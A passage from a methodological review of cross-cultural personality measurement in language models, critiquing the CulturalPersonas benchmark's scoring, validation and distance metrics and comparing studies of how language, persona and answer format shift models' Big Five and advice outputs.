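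Response styles can also shift a whole trait. One of them, extreme responding, is a preference for the ends of the scale. Two countries could hold the same opinions, with 80% of people agreeing with a statement and 20% disagreeing, and still differ by 0.6 points on average. The average is 4.2 if everybody answers 5 or 1, and 3.6 if everybody answers 4 or 2.

The habit of agreeing with everything also shifts scores when a questionnaire's keys are unbalanced, as the IPIP-50's are. Someone who answered 4 throughout would score 3.2 for extraversion and 2.8 for agreeableness on Johnson's 300-statement questionnaire, but 3.5 and about 2.6 on his 120-statement version. The longer version is clearly the safer norm here. Johnson doubts that such habits matter much in personality tests, and McCrae and Terracciano found that they did not explain their results for average scores.

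McCrae and Terracciano were more worried about the spread of scores, which was narrower in Asian and African cultures than in European and American ones. The spread was also narrower where the data were of poorer quality (a correlation of 0.66 across cultures), and they concluded that the differences in spread may be largely or entirely artefacts. This is a problem when a model is scored on how well it reproduces a country's whole distribution, because the model could score well by reproducing how people filled in the form rather than their personalities.

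Dey and colleagues compare a model's answers to scenarios with people's answers to questionnaire statements. A score of 4 for stopping at a street festival and a score of 4 for "Prefer variety to routine" need not reflect the same level of openness, even within one country. Having a few hundred people in each country answer both the scenarios and the questionnaire would put the scores on a common scale.

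### The puzzle of conscientiousness

Conscientiousness has caused the most argument. In self-reports from 36 cultures that McCrae had analysed earlier, Japan scored low on it, despite its reputation for hard work. One possible reason is the reference-group effect, which Steven Heine and colleagues described in 2002. People rate themselves by comparison with those around them, so someone who is always on time in a town where everybody arrives early may rate themselves as not very punctual. If each country has its own standard, self-ratings can't be used to rank countries, only people within the same country.

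In 2008, Heine, Emma Buchtel and Ara Norenzayan tested national self-reports of conscientiousness by comparing them with indicators that don't depend on self-image, such as walking speed, the speed of postal clerks, the accuracy of public clocks, wealth and life expectancy. The self-reports did not match these indicators as expected. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) note in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries* that richer countries with longer life expectancy generally have lower self-reported conscientiousness, whereas among individuals, more conscientious people tend to be richer and live longer.

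This evidence isn't decisive, because a correlation between countries does not have to match the one between individuals, and clocks may be accurate because a city can afford to maintain them. But Mõttus and colleagues saw no good reason why conscientious populations should be poor and short-lived, and they took the result as a sign that the scores could be biased.

Heine and colleagues found that national character, meaning people's beliefs about what their compatriots are typically like, did track their indicators. *National character does not reflect mean personality trait levels in 49 cultures* (2005) collected such beliefs from 3,989 people and found that they did not match average trait scores from either self-reports or ratings by others. This mismatch could mean that the stereotypes are wrong or that the averages are. Deciding between them requires evidence independent of both, and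 for conscientiousness the 2008 indicators favour the stereotypes.

Mõttus and colleagues tested the reference-group explanation with anchoring vignettes. They had 2,965 students in 20 countries rate themselves and 30 fictional people, whose descriptions ranged from very low to very high conscientiousness. Apart from translation and local names, everyone read the same descriptions, so differences between countries in the ratings of the fictional people must come from the raters. If the Japanese apply a stricter standard, they should give lower ratings to the fictional people as well as to themselves.

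In their first analysis, published in 2011, they found little sign of this. Respondents in countries that rated the fictional people harshly did not consistently rate themselves harshly. The method assumes that people judge the fictional people by the same standard as themselves, which may not be true. Still, it is the most direct test of the effect described here, and the result should lower confidence that reference groups explain the puzzle.

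The reply to Heine removes one suspected distortion, but the national averages may still be distorted by extreme responding, the tendency to choose the ends of the scale. In the 2012 paper, the same researchers used the vignettes to measure how often each country's students did this. The countries differed clearly, and the differences were correlated with average self-reported conscientiousness. Correcting for them changed the ranking of countries and how well it predicted outside indicators. In 20 of the 22 samples, the average for every conscientiousness item was above the midpoint, where extreme responding pushes an average up.

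Either distortion could make an accurate simulation look wrong. Suppose Japanese people understate their conscientiousness on questionnaires, and a model told to be Japanese accurately describes how a typical office worker in Osaka prepares for a meeting. The model's conscientiousness score would be higher than the norm, and a model that gave vaguer answers would match the norm better.

### What a fixed list of traits leaves out

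All the norms so far describe people on the same five traits. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge the objection that psychologists should not apply Western ways of thinking to the rest of the world uncritically. In the 1990s, Fanny Cheung, one of the critics they cite, and her colleagues in Hong Kong and mainland China developed an alternative, the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory. They drew on existing psychology and on how Chinese people describe one another, including in novels and proverbs. Some of its scales have no obvious Western counterpart, such as concern for face, harmony and *renqing*, the give and take of favours within a relationship.

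When the researchers analysed the inventory together with a Big Five questionnaire, several of these scales formed a separate factor, which they named interpersonal relatedness. The original inventory also had no separate factor for openness. A model could therefore match a Chinese sample on all five traits and still give different answers about when to return a favour.

In the Twenty Statements Test, people complete the phrase "I am" twenty times in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. Researchers then sort the answers into categories such as traits ("I am honest") and roles ("I am a student"). In 1989 Steven Cousins reported that American students described themselves with abstract traits much more often than Japanese students did. When he asked them to describe themselves in particular settings, such as at home or at school, the pattern reversed.

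Together, the two results suggest that Japanese students find it odd to claim a trait without giving a situation. This seems more likely than that they think less in terms of traits, which the first result alone might suggest. For them, "I am talkative" may need to specify when or with whom. If so, a questionnaire of statements without situations would suit American respondents better than Japanese ones, and that difference would affect the comparison with a model. However, sorting free-format answers takes judgement, which brings back the scoring problems of free text. The format also yields no ready-made distribution of agreeableness to compare a model with.

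### Two ways to measure the gap

Dey and colleagues compare the human and simulated distributions with two statistics, and lower values of both mean a closer match. The Wasserstein distance is how far probability must be moved, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of people at or below each score.

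Suppose the shares of human answers at scores 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.15. One model always answers 4, and another picks a score at random. On a scale with one-point steps, the Wasserstein distance between a model's answers and the human answers is the sum of the gaps between their cumulative shares at each score.

| Share at or below each score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Wasserstein (sum) | Kolmogorov–Smirnov (largest) |
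|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.00 | | |
| Model that always answers 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 | **0.95** | **0.55** |
| Model that answers at random | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | |
| Gap | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | **0.45** | **0.20** |

The first distance is 0.95, because turning the human distribution into one where everybody scores 4 means moving 5% of people three points, 15% two points, and 50% (35% plus 15%) one point.

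The Wasserstein distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can differ. If a model moves 5% of people from a score of 5 to 4, both are 0.05. If it moves them from 5 to 1, the Wasserstein distance rises to 0.20 but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic stays at 0.05, because it doesn't measure how far people have moved.

In the example, the model that answers at random is less than half as far from the human distribution as the one that always answers 4. The random model's answers don't depend on the country or even the question. It is closer because its scores are spread out, as people's are.

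The same thing happens with averages over many questions. Suppose a country's trait scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that gets the average right but gives every simulated citizen the same score has a distance of about 0.40. A model with the right spread but an average that is off by 0.3 points has a distance of 0.30, so it counts as the closer match. As explained earlier, sampling each answer independently makes simulated citizens nearly identical, so a researcher could shorten the distance simply by adding random noise to their scores.

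We can learn little about individual people even from a distance of zero. Shuffling each trait's scores separately among the citizens of a perfect simulation would leave all five distances at zero, but it would destroy the relationships between traits and any connection between a citizen's background and personality.

A related problem arises when models imitate particular people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a Big Five questionnaire as that person. They compared the results with scores drawn at random from a general population and with the models' answers without the posts. The posts did not consistently improve accuracy, and the models were most accurate for people who scored near the middle of a trait. Average error had obscured this pattern because most people score near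 the middle, so a guess in that range is rarely far off.

National comparisons need the same kind of baseline. An obvious choice is to score a sample of Americans, or of everyone in Johnson's data, as if their answers were a model's simulation of Brazilians. Dey and colleagues also computed distances between the human samples, which provide a rough version of this baseline. The distance from the American to the Brazilian sample was 0.31 for openness, 0.42 for extraversion, 0.46 for neuroticism, 0.53 for agreeableness and 0.85 for conscientiousness.

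The last figure is suspiciously large. If it is in standard deviations, it is about two-thirds of the 1.31 gap between the highest and lowest of the 36 cultures in McCrae's self-report data. If it is in points on the five-point scale, the difference is even larger, because people's averages on that scale usually have a standard deviation well below 1. A sample of 661 Brazilians is too big for sampling error to explain the figure, but unusual visitors, response styles or a problem in the calculation might. Until the cause is known, a model that reproduces the Brazilian conscientiousness score may be reproducing a quirk of the data.

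## How do culturally grounded scenarios change the traits a model expresses?

The human norms stay the same whichever test a model takes, so researchers can compare how close each test brings the model to them. Dey and colleagues claim that their culturally grounded scenarios cut the Wasserstein distance from these norms by more than 20% compared with other tests. This holds on average for fixed answers, but the reduction is less than half as large in free text. The study also changed several things besides the local setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the setting.

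### From 30 articles to 3,000 questions

CulturalPersonas covers Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. For each country, Dey and colleagues collected 30 highly cited academic articles on its culture, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the test from them. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for the documents most relevant to a request (here, the top five) and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4o worked in four steps:

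1. It wrote ten norms for each country, each a single sentence about the people who live there.
2. It turned every norm into ten everyday scenarios of one or two sentences.
3. For every scenario, it wrote five role-play questions, one for each Big Five trait.
4. For every question, it wrote five answers, graded from very high to low on the trait.

This gives 100 scenarios and 500 questions per country. Ten sentences are a narrow basis for that many questions, and a mistake in one norm affects 50 of them.

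GPT-4o also checked its own scenarios and questions and rewrote the ones it rejected. This probably caught some questions that didn't follow from their scenario, but it is less likely to have caught mistaken ideas about Brazil, because the same model wrote and checked the material. The preprint includes all the prompts, and the one for checking answers is nearly identical to the one for writing them. It contains no instruction to give a verdict, so it is unclear how GPT-4o checked the answers, or whether it did.

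### A traffic jam in Brazil

One of the Brazilian norms is *jeitinho*, a knack for finding quick and creative ways around a problem. In the scenario built on it, a man called Lucas is stuck in traffic and may miss an important meeting, so he takes side streets that only locals know. The openness question is the earlier one about a street festival, which he comes across on the way. Its five answers are, in shortened form:

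| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | Take some time to explore the festival |
| 4 | Explore it quickly, then move on |
| 3 | Glance around for a moment |
| 2 | Probably carry on, unless something catches his eye |
| 1 | Stick to the route |

In this Brazilian scenario, *jeitinho* only explains why Lucas takes the side street. It doesn't affect the choice he makes there, and a commuter in Lyon could face the same five options. The question also mixes two traits, since a curious person who hates being late would drive past the festival and score as closed-minded.

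In a Japanese example, the norm of punctuality and respect for other people's time does affect the choice. A businessman arrives ten minutes early for a meeting to go over his notes, and a junior colleague asks him for advice. The most agreeable answer is to help and trust that there will still be time to prepare. The least agreeable is to say that he is unavailable because the meeting comes first. A model that gives weight to this norm has a reason to protect the preparation time, and would then score as less agreeable than a model that ignored the norm.

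"Culturally grounded" therefore covers two kinds of question. In some, the culture is only background, while in others it changes what a considerate person would do, and that change appears in the score as a difference in personality. Dey and colleagues don't separate the two kinds, and a change in the total score is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions belong to each.

### What two annotators per country checked

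Dey and colleagues recruited two students born and raised in each country. The students judged whether each of the ten norms was relevant, matched ten scenarios to the norms they came from, and reviewed 50 questions, a tenth of the country's total. For each question, they said whether it tested its trait and whether the answers were ordered from more of the trait to less.

The two annotators agreed on every norm in five countries and on 90% of those in Saudi Arabia. Agreement was 93% to 98% for scenarios and 92% to 99% for questions and answers. These figures are less impressive than they look because they are not corrected for chance. Two annotators who each approved 95% of the questions at random would agree 90.5% of the time.

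Matching scenarios to norms is a tougher check, because people guessing among ten norms would agree only about 10% of the time. But two people who match ten scenarios could agree on 90% or 100% of them, not 98%, so that figure must come from a larger sample or a different calculation.

The annotators reviewed the questions but did not take the test, and neither did anyone else in the six countries, so nobody knows whether open-minded Brazilians pick the festival. Each pair of students also saw only their own country's material, so no one judged whether a 4 in a scenario set in a Japanese office means the same as a 4 in one set on a Brazilian side street. The validation gives fair support to the claim that the scenarios are recognisably local, but whether they measure personality is still an open question.

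### Three models, two formats

Dey and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. Every prompt primed the model with two of the country's ten cultural norms, so the scores describe how a model imitates a local person, not its default character. They chose norms that both annotators had endorsed, and used only two because very long prompts can make models perform worse.

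With fixed answers, Dey and colleagues compared CulturalPersonas with the Big Five Inventory, both versions of the IPIP-NEO, TRAIT and Big5Chat. Big5Chat is an odd choice because Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, built it as a set of 100,000 dialogues for training models to express personality. Dey and colleagues used about 100 of its items per trait as a test. In free text, they compared CulturalPersonas only with TRAIT and Big5Chat, because a questionnaire statement such as "I talk a lot" isn't a prompt for a written reply.

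The table shows the percentage by which the Wasserstein distance from the human norm was smaller with CulturalPersonas than with each other test, averaged over the three models. A figure of 20 means that a model 1.0 away from the norm on another test was 0.8 away on CulturalPersonas. The last row is a simple average of the six countries.

| Country | Big Five Inventory | IPIP-NEO, 120 | IPIP-NEO, 300 | TRAIT | Big5Chat | TRAIT, free text | Big5Chat, free text |
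|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 19.1 | 24.5 | 20.2 | 26.1 | 22.0 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| India | 14.8 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Japan | 16.0 | 23.0 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 32.8 | 17.4 | 6.2 |
| United States | 12.2 | 17.2 | 18.3 | 16.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 21.1 | 25.0 | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.4 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| South Africa | 25.9 | 22.6 | 19.8 | 30.0 | 32.9 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
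| Average | 18.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

CulturalPersonas reduced the distance to the human norms in every comparison. With fixed answers, 20 of the 30 reductions were above 20%. In free text, the largest reduction was 17.4%, for Japan compared with TRAIT.

Dey and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in free text to the difficulty of the task, since a model has to show a trait in its own words instead of picking an answer that shows it. The scoring could also be responsible. As explained earlier, their similarity method pulls the score of almost any reply towards the midpoint. If it does this on all three tests, their scores will be similar, which leaves little room for gains. The small free-text gains are therefore weak evidence that the local setting matters less when models write freely.

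The American results are the most informative because the Big Five Inventory and the IPIP-NEO come from American psychology, and chat models already tend to lean towards American norms. If the local setting caused most of the gain, the gain for the United States would be close to zero. It averages 18.1% with fixed answers, compared with 23.6% for the other five countries, and 5.2% in free text, compared with 9.7%.

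The American scenarios also draw on local norms, so some of that 18.1% could still come from the setting. But the simplest reading is that most of the improvement is unrelated to foreign customs, which account for perhaps five points. This estimate comes from one country with an unusually large human sample, so I would not rely on the exact number.

The graded answers could explain much of the rest. GPT-4o was prompted to make every answer a respectful and workable response to the situation. A chat model can give itself top marks for "Respect others" on a questionnaire, but when it has to choose among five reasonable ways to treat a junior colleague, it may well pick the second or third. Its scores for every country would then move towards the middle of the scale, where most people are. This would also explain why models came about 21% closer to the human norms on CulturalPersonas than on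 either version of the IPIP-NEO, even though those norms come from people's answers to the IPIP-NEO.

### What happens without the priming

Dey and colleagues also removed the persona prompt and gave the models only the scenarios and questions. This raised the average distance for Brazil by 31.2%, which means the prompt had cut it by about 24%. Switching from the other five tests to CulturalPersonas cut the distance for Brazil by a similar amount (22.4%). The persona prompt also helped on the other tests, so its benefit does not depend on local scenarios. It helped least for the United States, as one would expect if the models already lean toward American traits.

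The direction of this result is believable, but its statistical support is unclear. The caption of the Brazilian chart describes significance levels of 5% and 1% from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test over the five traits. With five pairs, the smallest p-value this test can produce is about 3% if one-sided and 6% if two-sided, so any result marked at the 1% level must come from more data than the caption describes.

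An example from Japan shows how priming changes the wording. In the scenario, a colleague has just presented a project and asks for feedback. Without priming, the model replies that the points were good but that one section is in the wrong place. When primed with a mention of Japan and its norms of harmony and group cohesion, it thanks the colleague, offers some feedback on the flow and adds, "We can discuss privately."

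The second reply is more tactful, and many people in Japan might prefer it. But the prompt had just stated that harmony matters, so the example mainly shows that the model can follow a hint. It is also unclear whether the trait has changed, since both replies offer criticism to help a colleague and the second is just gentler. Similarly, in the Japanese version of another scenario, GPT-4o-mini says it would "bow deeply" when apologising to a colleague, while on the other two tests it only apologises. The bow makes the reply more Japanese, but it doesn't show that the speaker is more agreeable.

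Dey and colleagues describe such replies as more expressive, based on their type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Averaged over countries and traits, the ratio is 0.73 for CulturalPersonas, 0.70 for Big5Chat and 0.69 for TRAIT. In a 20-word reply, that is a difference of less than one word.

The removal test also removes three things at once: the instruction to imagine being someone, the country's name and the two norms. Dey and colleagues tried a shorter prompt, "You are someone from {country}", which should help separate their effects, and they report that it brought little improvement. But the table meant to show this repeats the main results' 30 fixed-answer figures for the other five tests under a different caption. Those figures match the averages of CulturalPersonas' trait-by-trait gains over the other tests, so the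 main table is probably right and the later one miscopied.

Only the column for CulturalPersonas is new. In it, the richer prompt cut the distance for Brazil by 21.4% compared with the short one, which would mean that the country's name alone does very little. But the largest benefit in the column is for the United States, at 31.3%, although the text says that priming helps least there. Both could be true only if telling a model that it is American made it noticeably less like Americans. The appendix has other errors, including an answer from an Indian question listed as a Saudi norm, so it seems wiser to wait for a corrected table.

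### Shared norms, coarse scores and test length

The two norms in the persona prompt come from the same list of ten used to create the scenarios. Each norm has ten scenarios with five questions each, so for 100 of a country's 500 questions, the prompt states the norm that the scenario illustrates. No other test has this advantage. Leaving out those 100 questions would be an easy way to check whether the overlap affects the results.

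The answer scales also differ. CulturalPersonas has five grades, while Dey and colleagues score every answer on TRAIT and Big5Chat as either 5 or 1. In the earlier example, 5%, 15%, 35%, 30% and 15% of human answers had scores of 1 to 5 respectively. If every answer from a model must score 1 or 5, its distribution will be at least 1.15 away from the human one, however well the model imitates people. The random model in that example could use all five grades and was only 0.45 away.

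That limit applies when researchers compare single answers. An average over many questions can fall anywhere between 1 and 5, but scoring with few grades can still exaggerate how strongly a model leans. A model that always leans slightly towards the agreeable side would average 4 if its answers were graded 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, but 5 if the only grades were 1 and 5.

Test length also affects the distance, because simulated citizens' average scores become more alike as the number of questions grows. Suppose people's averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model has the right mean, and its answers to each question are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point. The distance would then be about 0.13 on a test with nine questions per trait and 0.32 on one with 100. The Big Five Inventory has eight to ten questions per trait, CulturalPersonas has 100 and TRAIT has 1,000. If the scores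 are averages of this kind, length alone would make CulturalPersonas look worse than the Big Five Inventory and slightly better than TRAIT.

The gains in the table are smallest against the Big Five Inventory and largest against Big5Chat and TRAIT. Big5Chat and TRAIT both have coarse scores and many questions, so we can't tell from the data which feature matters more. The comparison with the Big Five Inventory may understate the gains from the scenarios.

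GPT-4o wrote the whole test, which may also have affected the results. GPT-4o-mini, from the same developer, came closest to the human norms in most countries, and Llama-3-8B came closer only for India. GPT-4o-mini may be the best of the three models, but it may also handle GPT-4o's phrasing better. Finally, all the questions are in English. Dey and colleagues chose this to keep language from interfering with the comparison, which is reasonable, but it leaves out much of how people in five of the six countries express themselves.

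### A comparison that would isolate the setting

A fair test of the local setting would change only the setting. Lucas's question, for example, needs a second version in which an unnamed commuter leaves a traffic jam, takes a side street and comes across a festival. The trait, the five answers and the persona prompt would stay the same, and the norms in the prompt would come from a list that wasn't used to write any of the scenarios. Any difference in the model's answers between the two versions would then come from the setting.

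Lucas's question may well show no difference, since none of his options depends on *jeitinho*. The Japanese question is more likely to show one. In its twin, the businessman would work in an office where nobody minds if a meeting starts late, so a model that understands the norm should be more willing to help the colleague in that version.

The direction of the differences would matter as much as their size. If local settings moved the scores by the same amount in all six countries, the likely cause would be richer detail rather than culture. Evidence for cultural grounding would be much stronger if they moved Japanese and Brazilian scores in different directions, each towards its own human norm. Giving the Japanese questions to a Brazilian persona would also show whether the model responds to the office setting or to its assigned nationality.

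The persona has to stay fixed because it can by itself change how close the model's answers are to human answers. *DeepPersona* (2025) gave personas from several countries an ordinary Big Five questionnaire with no local scenarios. Its more detailed personas came closer to human answers on most measures than simpler cultural prompts did.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) ran a matched comparison of this kind, though not on personality, in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. They wrote conversations with slots for cultural cues and filled them for ten countries. In one version, the user mentions a French shop. In another, the user says they are from France, and in a third, all the cues are neutral. The user then asks about a picture, for example what temperature it shows, and the model should answer in the units of the user's country.

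Given a single cue, the models went from almost never guessing the user's country correctly to doing so about 80% of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models nearly closed this gap. Similarly, in a personality test, a model might recognise that a scenario is set in Japan and still answer as it would anywhere else, so unchanged scores would not mean that it lacked the relevant knowledge. However, units are much easier to test than agreeableness because there is a correct answer.

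### Newer models and later tests

The three models in the study date from 2024, and two are small. No published study appears to have run CulturalPersonas on newer models, so it is unknown whether the gains would hold for them. Later studies do place models in culturally specific situations, but they measure things other than the Big Five.

For *SocialCC*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,060 scenarios by hand, covering 60 countries. In each one, the tested model plays a character with a goal, such as scheduling a meeting, while another model steers it towards a cultural mistake, such as holding the meeting on a Dutch national holiday. The researchers score whether the model notices the problem, whether it knows the relevant custom and how it behaves. Qwen2-7B, one of the models in Dey and colleagues' study, noticed the problem in 28% of the scenarios but knew the custom in 44%. Llama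 3.1 70B noticed the problem in 68% and earned the top score for behaviour in 52%.

These results make it risky to treat a model's replies in a local scenario as a sign of its character. A model that proposes a meeting on a colleague's holiday looks inconsiderate, but it may only have overlooked the date.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) studies individualism and collectivism using everyday requests for advice in ten countries. Its four conditions separate the prompt's language from the country it names, a control that CulturalPersonas lacks.

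The most recent evidence on current models comes from *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for six risky behaviours such as political bias and stereotyping. The model remains an assistant throughout, while the user and the situation vary by culture. The researchers ran each test for 12 countries and once with no culture specified. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the strength of the behaviour from 1 to 10.

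Cultural settings changed some scores greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score for political bias fell from 8.8 with no culture specified to 2.7 across the 12 countries, while GPT-4o's score for stereotyping rose from 2.9 to 5.5. Other scores hardly changed, and Anthropic's models stayed close to 1 on two of the behaviours wherever the scenario took place. The effect of a local setting therefore depends on the model and the behaviour, and its direction is hard to predict.

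These comparisons are not matched either, because Ayad and colleagues had a model write new scenarios for each culture, which changed the subject along with the setting. The political questions with no culture specified were about American conservatives and progressives, while those for non-Western countries brought in religion and colonial history. A model could be biased about the first subject and careful about the others without adapting to the culture. Each country's average also comes from only nine conversations, and the figures quoted here are among the largest gaps in 78 combinations of model and behaviour.

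Ayad and colleagues also tested whether one grading works everywhere, as CulturalPersonas assumes throughout. They showed 31 short dialogues to 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, and asked whether the AI was displaying the behaviour in question. The dialogues addressed 11 questions of judgement, such as whether helping with a practical task endorses the false belief behind it. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of the 11 questions. For four of them, the majority said yes in some countries and no in others.

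With five people per country, one vote can change the majority, so some of this disagreement is noise. But if people in different countries disagree about whether a reply contains a stereotype, they may also disagree about whether refusing to help a colleague before a meeting is unkind. GPT-4o assigned the grades in CulturalPersonas, and only two people per country checked a sample of them.

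## Do the country named, the language and the answer format change the result?

CulturalPersonas names a country in the prompt and asks every question in English. A researcher who wants a model to answer like someone in Japan could instead ask in Japanese, with or without naming Japan. These changes can have different and even opposite effects on the scores. The answer format matters too, because a change that greatly affects what a model writes may hardly affect which option it picks.

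Only a few of the studies in this section measure personality. The others measure values (what a respondent thinks is important) or the advice a model gives. These other studies can show how easily a change of language or format alters a model's answers, but not whether it would make the model score as more or less agreeable.

### Americans and South Koreans in two languages

*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak, 2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 play an adult from the United States or South Korea and answer a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in English or Korean. The study, run in August 2023, collected 1,000 questionnaires for each combination of model, country and language, or 8,000 in total. GPT-3.5's answers were so inconsistent that the main analysis uses only GPT-4.

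The main test compared Americans answering in English with Koreans answering in Korean. GPT-4 gave the Koreans lower scores on all five traits (with neuroticism reversed into emotional stability), as in earlier studies of people. A model that scored Koreans slightly lower on everything would also get all five right, so the matches don't count as five separate successes.

The main test also changed nationality and language at the same time. The paper gives averages for all four combinations, so we can separate their effects. The table shows differences in points on a scale from 2 to 14, and a minus sign means the Korean version scored lower. The last two columns show the average effect of changing only the nationality or only the language. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

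| Trait | People | GPT-4, both changed | GPT-4, nationality only | GPT-4, language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| Agreeableness | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Emotional stability | −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Openness | −2.3 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Almost all of the difference in conscientiousness comes from the language. Even the American persona's score fell from 12.57 to 11.71 when the test was in Korean. For extraversion, naming South Korea lowered the score by 1.1 points and using Korean raised it by 0.7. The result matches the human difference only because these effects partly cancel out.

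"Language" here includes the wording of the Korean questionnaire, so the translation could produce part of the drop. The human comparison has the same problem because the Americans answered in English and the Koreans in Korean. The two groups' openness scores differ by 0.99 standard deviations on this questionnaire, but those of other samples from the two countries differ by only 0.08 on the 120-statement IPIP-NEO.

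GPT-4's scores were also too high, by an average of 1.1 points for Americans and 1.7 for Koreans, and varied much less than people's. Its conscientiousness scores for Americans had a standard deviation of 0.75, compared with 2.64 among people. As in the faking experiment, this low variation inflates the effect sizes. GPT-4's gap in conscientiousness was smaller in points than the human gap, but its effect size was about twice as large (1.10 against 0.56).

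The low variation is unsurprising, since every simulated American had the same one-line description. Differences between them came from the randomness of sampling, which Niszczota and colleagues had set to its maximum. This also helps explain why answers to the two items on emotional stability hardly agreed. Their reliability was 0.19 in English, compared with 0.73 in the original human study.

In another early study, *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) measured values using personas without a nationality. Each persona given to GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 cared greatly about either individualism or collectivism. The personas lowered agreement with the opposite value about three times as much as they raised agreement with their own. But the individualist personas answered only in English, German and French, and the collectivist personas only in Chinese, Japanese and Korean,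 so the study can't show how a collectivist persona would answer in English.

### English and Japanese conversations

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026), a newer personality study, changes the language without naming a country. GPT-5.2 agents talked to each other for ten turns. The prompt gave one agent a high level of one Big Five trait or no trait, made it a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, and told it to be emotional, rational or neither. The researchers generated 20 conversations for each of the 54 combinations in each language, or 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the agent's traits from 1 to 5.

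The English and Japanese averages for the same combination typically differed by 0.30 points (agreeableness) to 0.50 points (neuroticism), depending on the trait. We can gauge the size of these differences by comparing them with the effect of changing the judge, since OpenAI's o3-mini also rated the English conversations.

| Trait | English against Japanese | One judge against another |
|---|---|---|
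| Openness | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The language mattered clearly more than the choice of judge only for neuroticism. The other language differences could still be real, because the same judge rated both languages, so any constant harshness would cancel out. But the judge worked from an English prompt and may interpret Japanese politeness differently, and no humans rated the conversations. The figures show the size of the differences but not which language scored higher.

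Nagao and colleagues describe the two combinations with the largest gaps between English and Japanese. An agent with no assigned trait, told to chat as emotionally as possible, seemed much more neurotic in English. An anxious salesperson told to be rational seemed calmer in Japanese. A study that used only one of these combinations would have found a large language difference, while most other combinations would have shown a smaller one.

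Style and role also had strong effects. In the English conversations, the emotional or rational style accounted for about 40% of the variation in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, and the role accounted for about 25% of the variation in openness. A researcher whose Japanese prompt was slightly more formal than the English one could therefore mistake an effect of style for an effect of language.

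### Writing in Korean or posing as a Korean speaker

The most direct comparison of language and persona is *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, August 2026), a study of advice. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models from Google and Alibaba, answered 600 questions from an English-language forum about everyday problems with colleagues, friends, partners and relatives.

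For the native-language version, the researchers translated each question into 12 languages. The model answered in that language and then translated its answer into English. For the persona version, the model got the original English question with the line "You are a native Korean speaker" (or Swedish, Arabic and so on) and answered in English. Two other versions help identify the cause of any difference. In one, the question was translated into the other language and back into English before the model answered in English. In the other, the model read the question in the other language but answered in English.

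GPT-4o rated the replies for style and for practical guidance, such as planning what to say or thinking through the consequences. A word-counting program measured positive tone. In a separate task, the models chose between confrontation (raising the issue directly), redirection (for example, through a mediator or a compromise) and disengagement.

The table shows averages over languages and models. The three free-text columns show differences from the plain English version, in standard deviations. "Attunement" means attention to feelings and relationships.

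| Version | Practical guidance | Attunement | Positive tone | Chose confrontation | Chose redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.1% | 52.0% |
| Question translated there and back | −0.09 | −0.07 | +0.01 | 35.4% | 50.3% |
| Question in other language, reply in English | −0.32 | −0.12 | +0.08 | 30.1% | 54.6% |
| Question and reply in other language | −0.54 | −0.38 | 0.00 | 28.8% | 57.6% |
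| English with native-speaker persona | −0.98 | −0.59 | +0.18 | 32.3% | 53.4% |

Whether the persona or the native language had the larger effect depended on the answer format. In free text, replies with the persona differed most from those in the plain English version. They sounded more positive but gave less practical help and paid less attention to the relationship. In the forced choice, the persona made little difference, and the native-language version had the largest effect, with models choosing confrontation less often and redirection more often.

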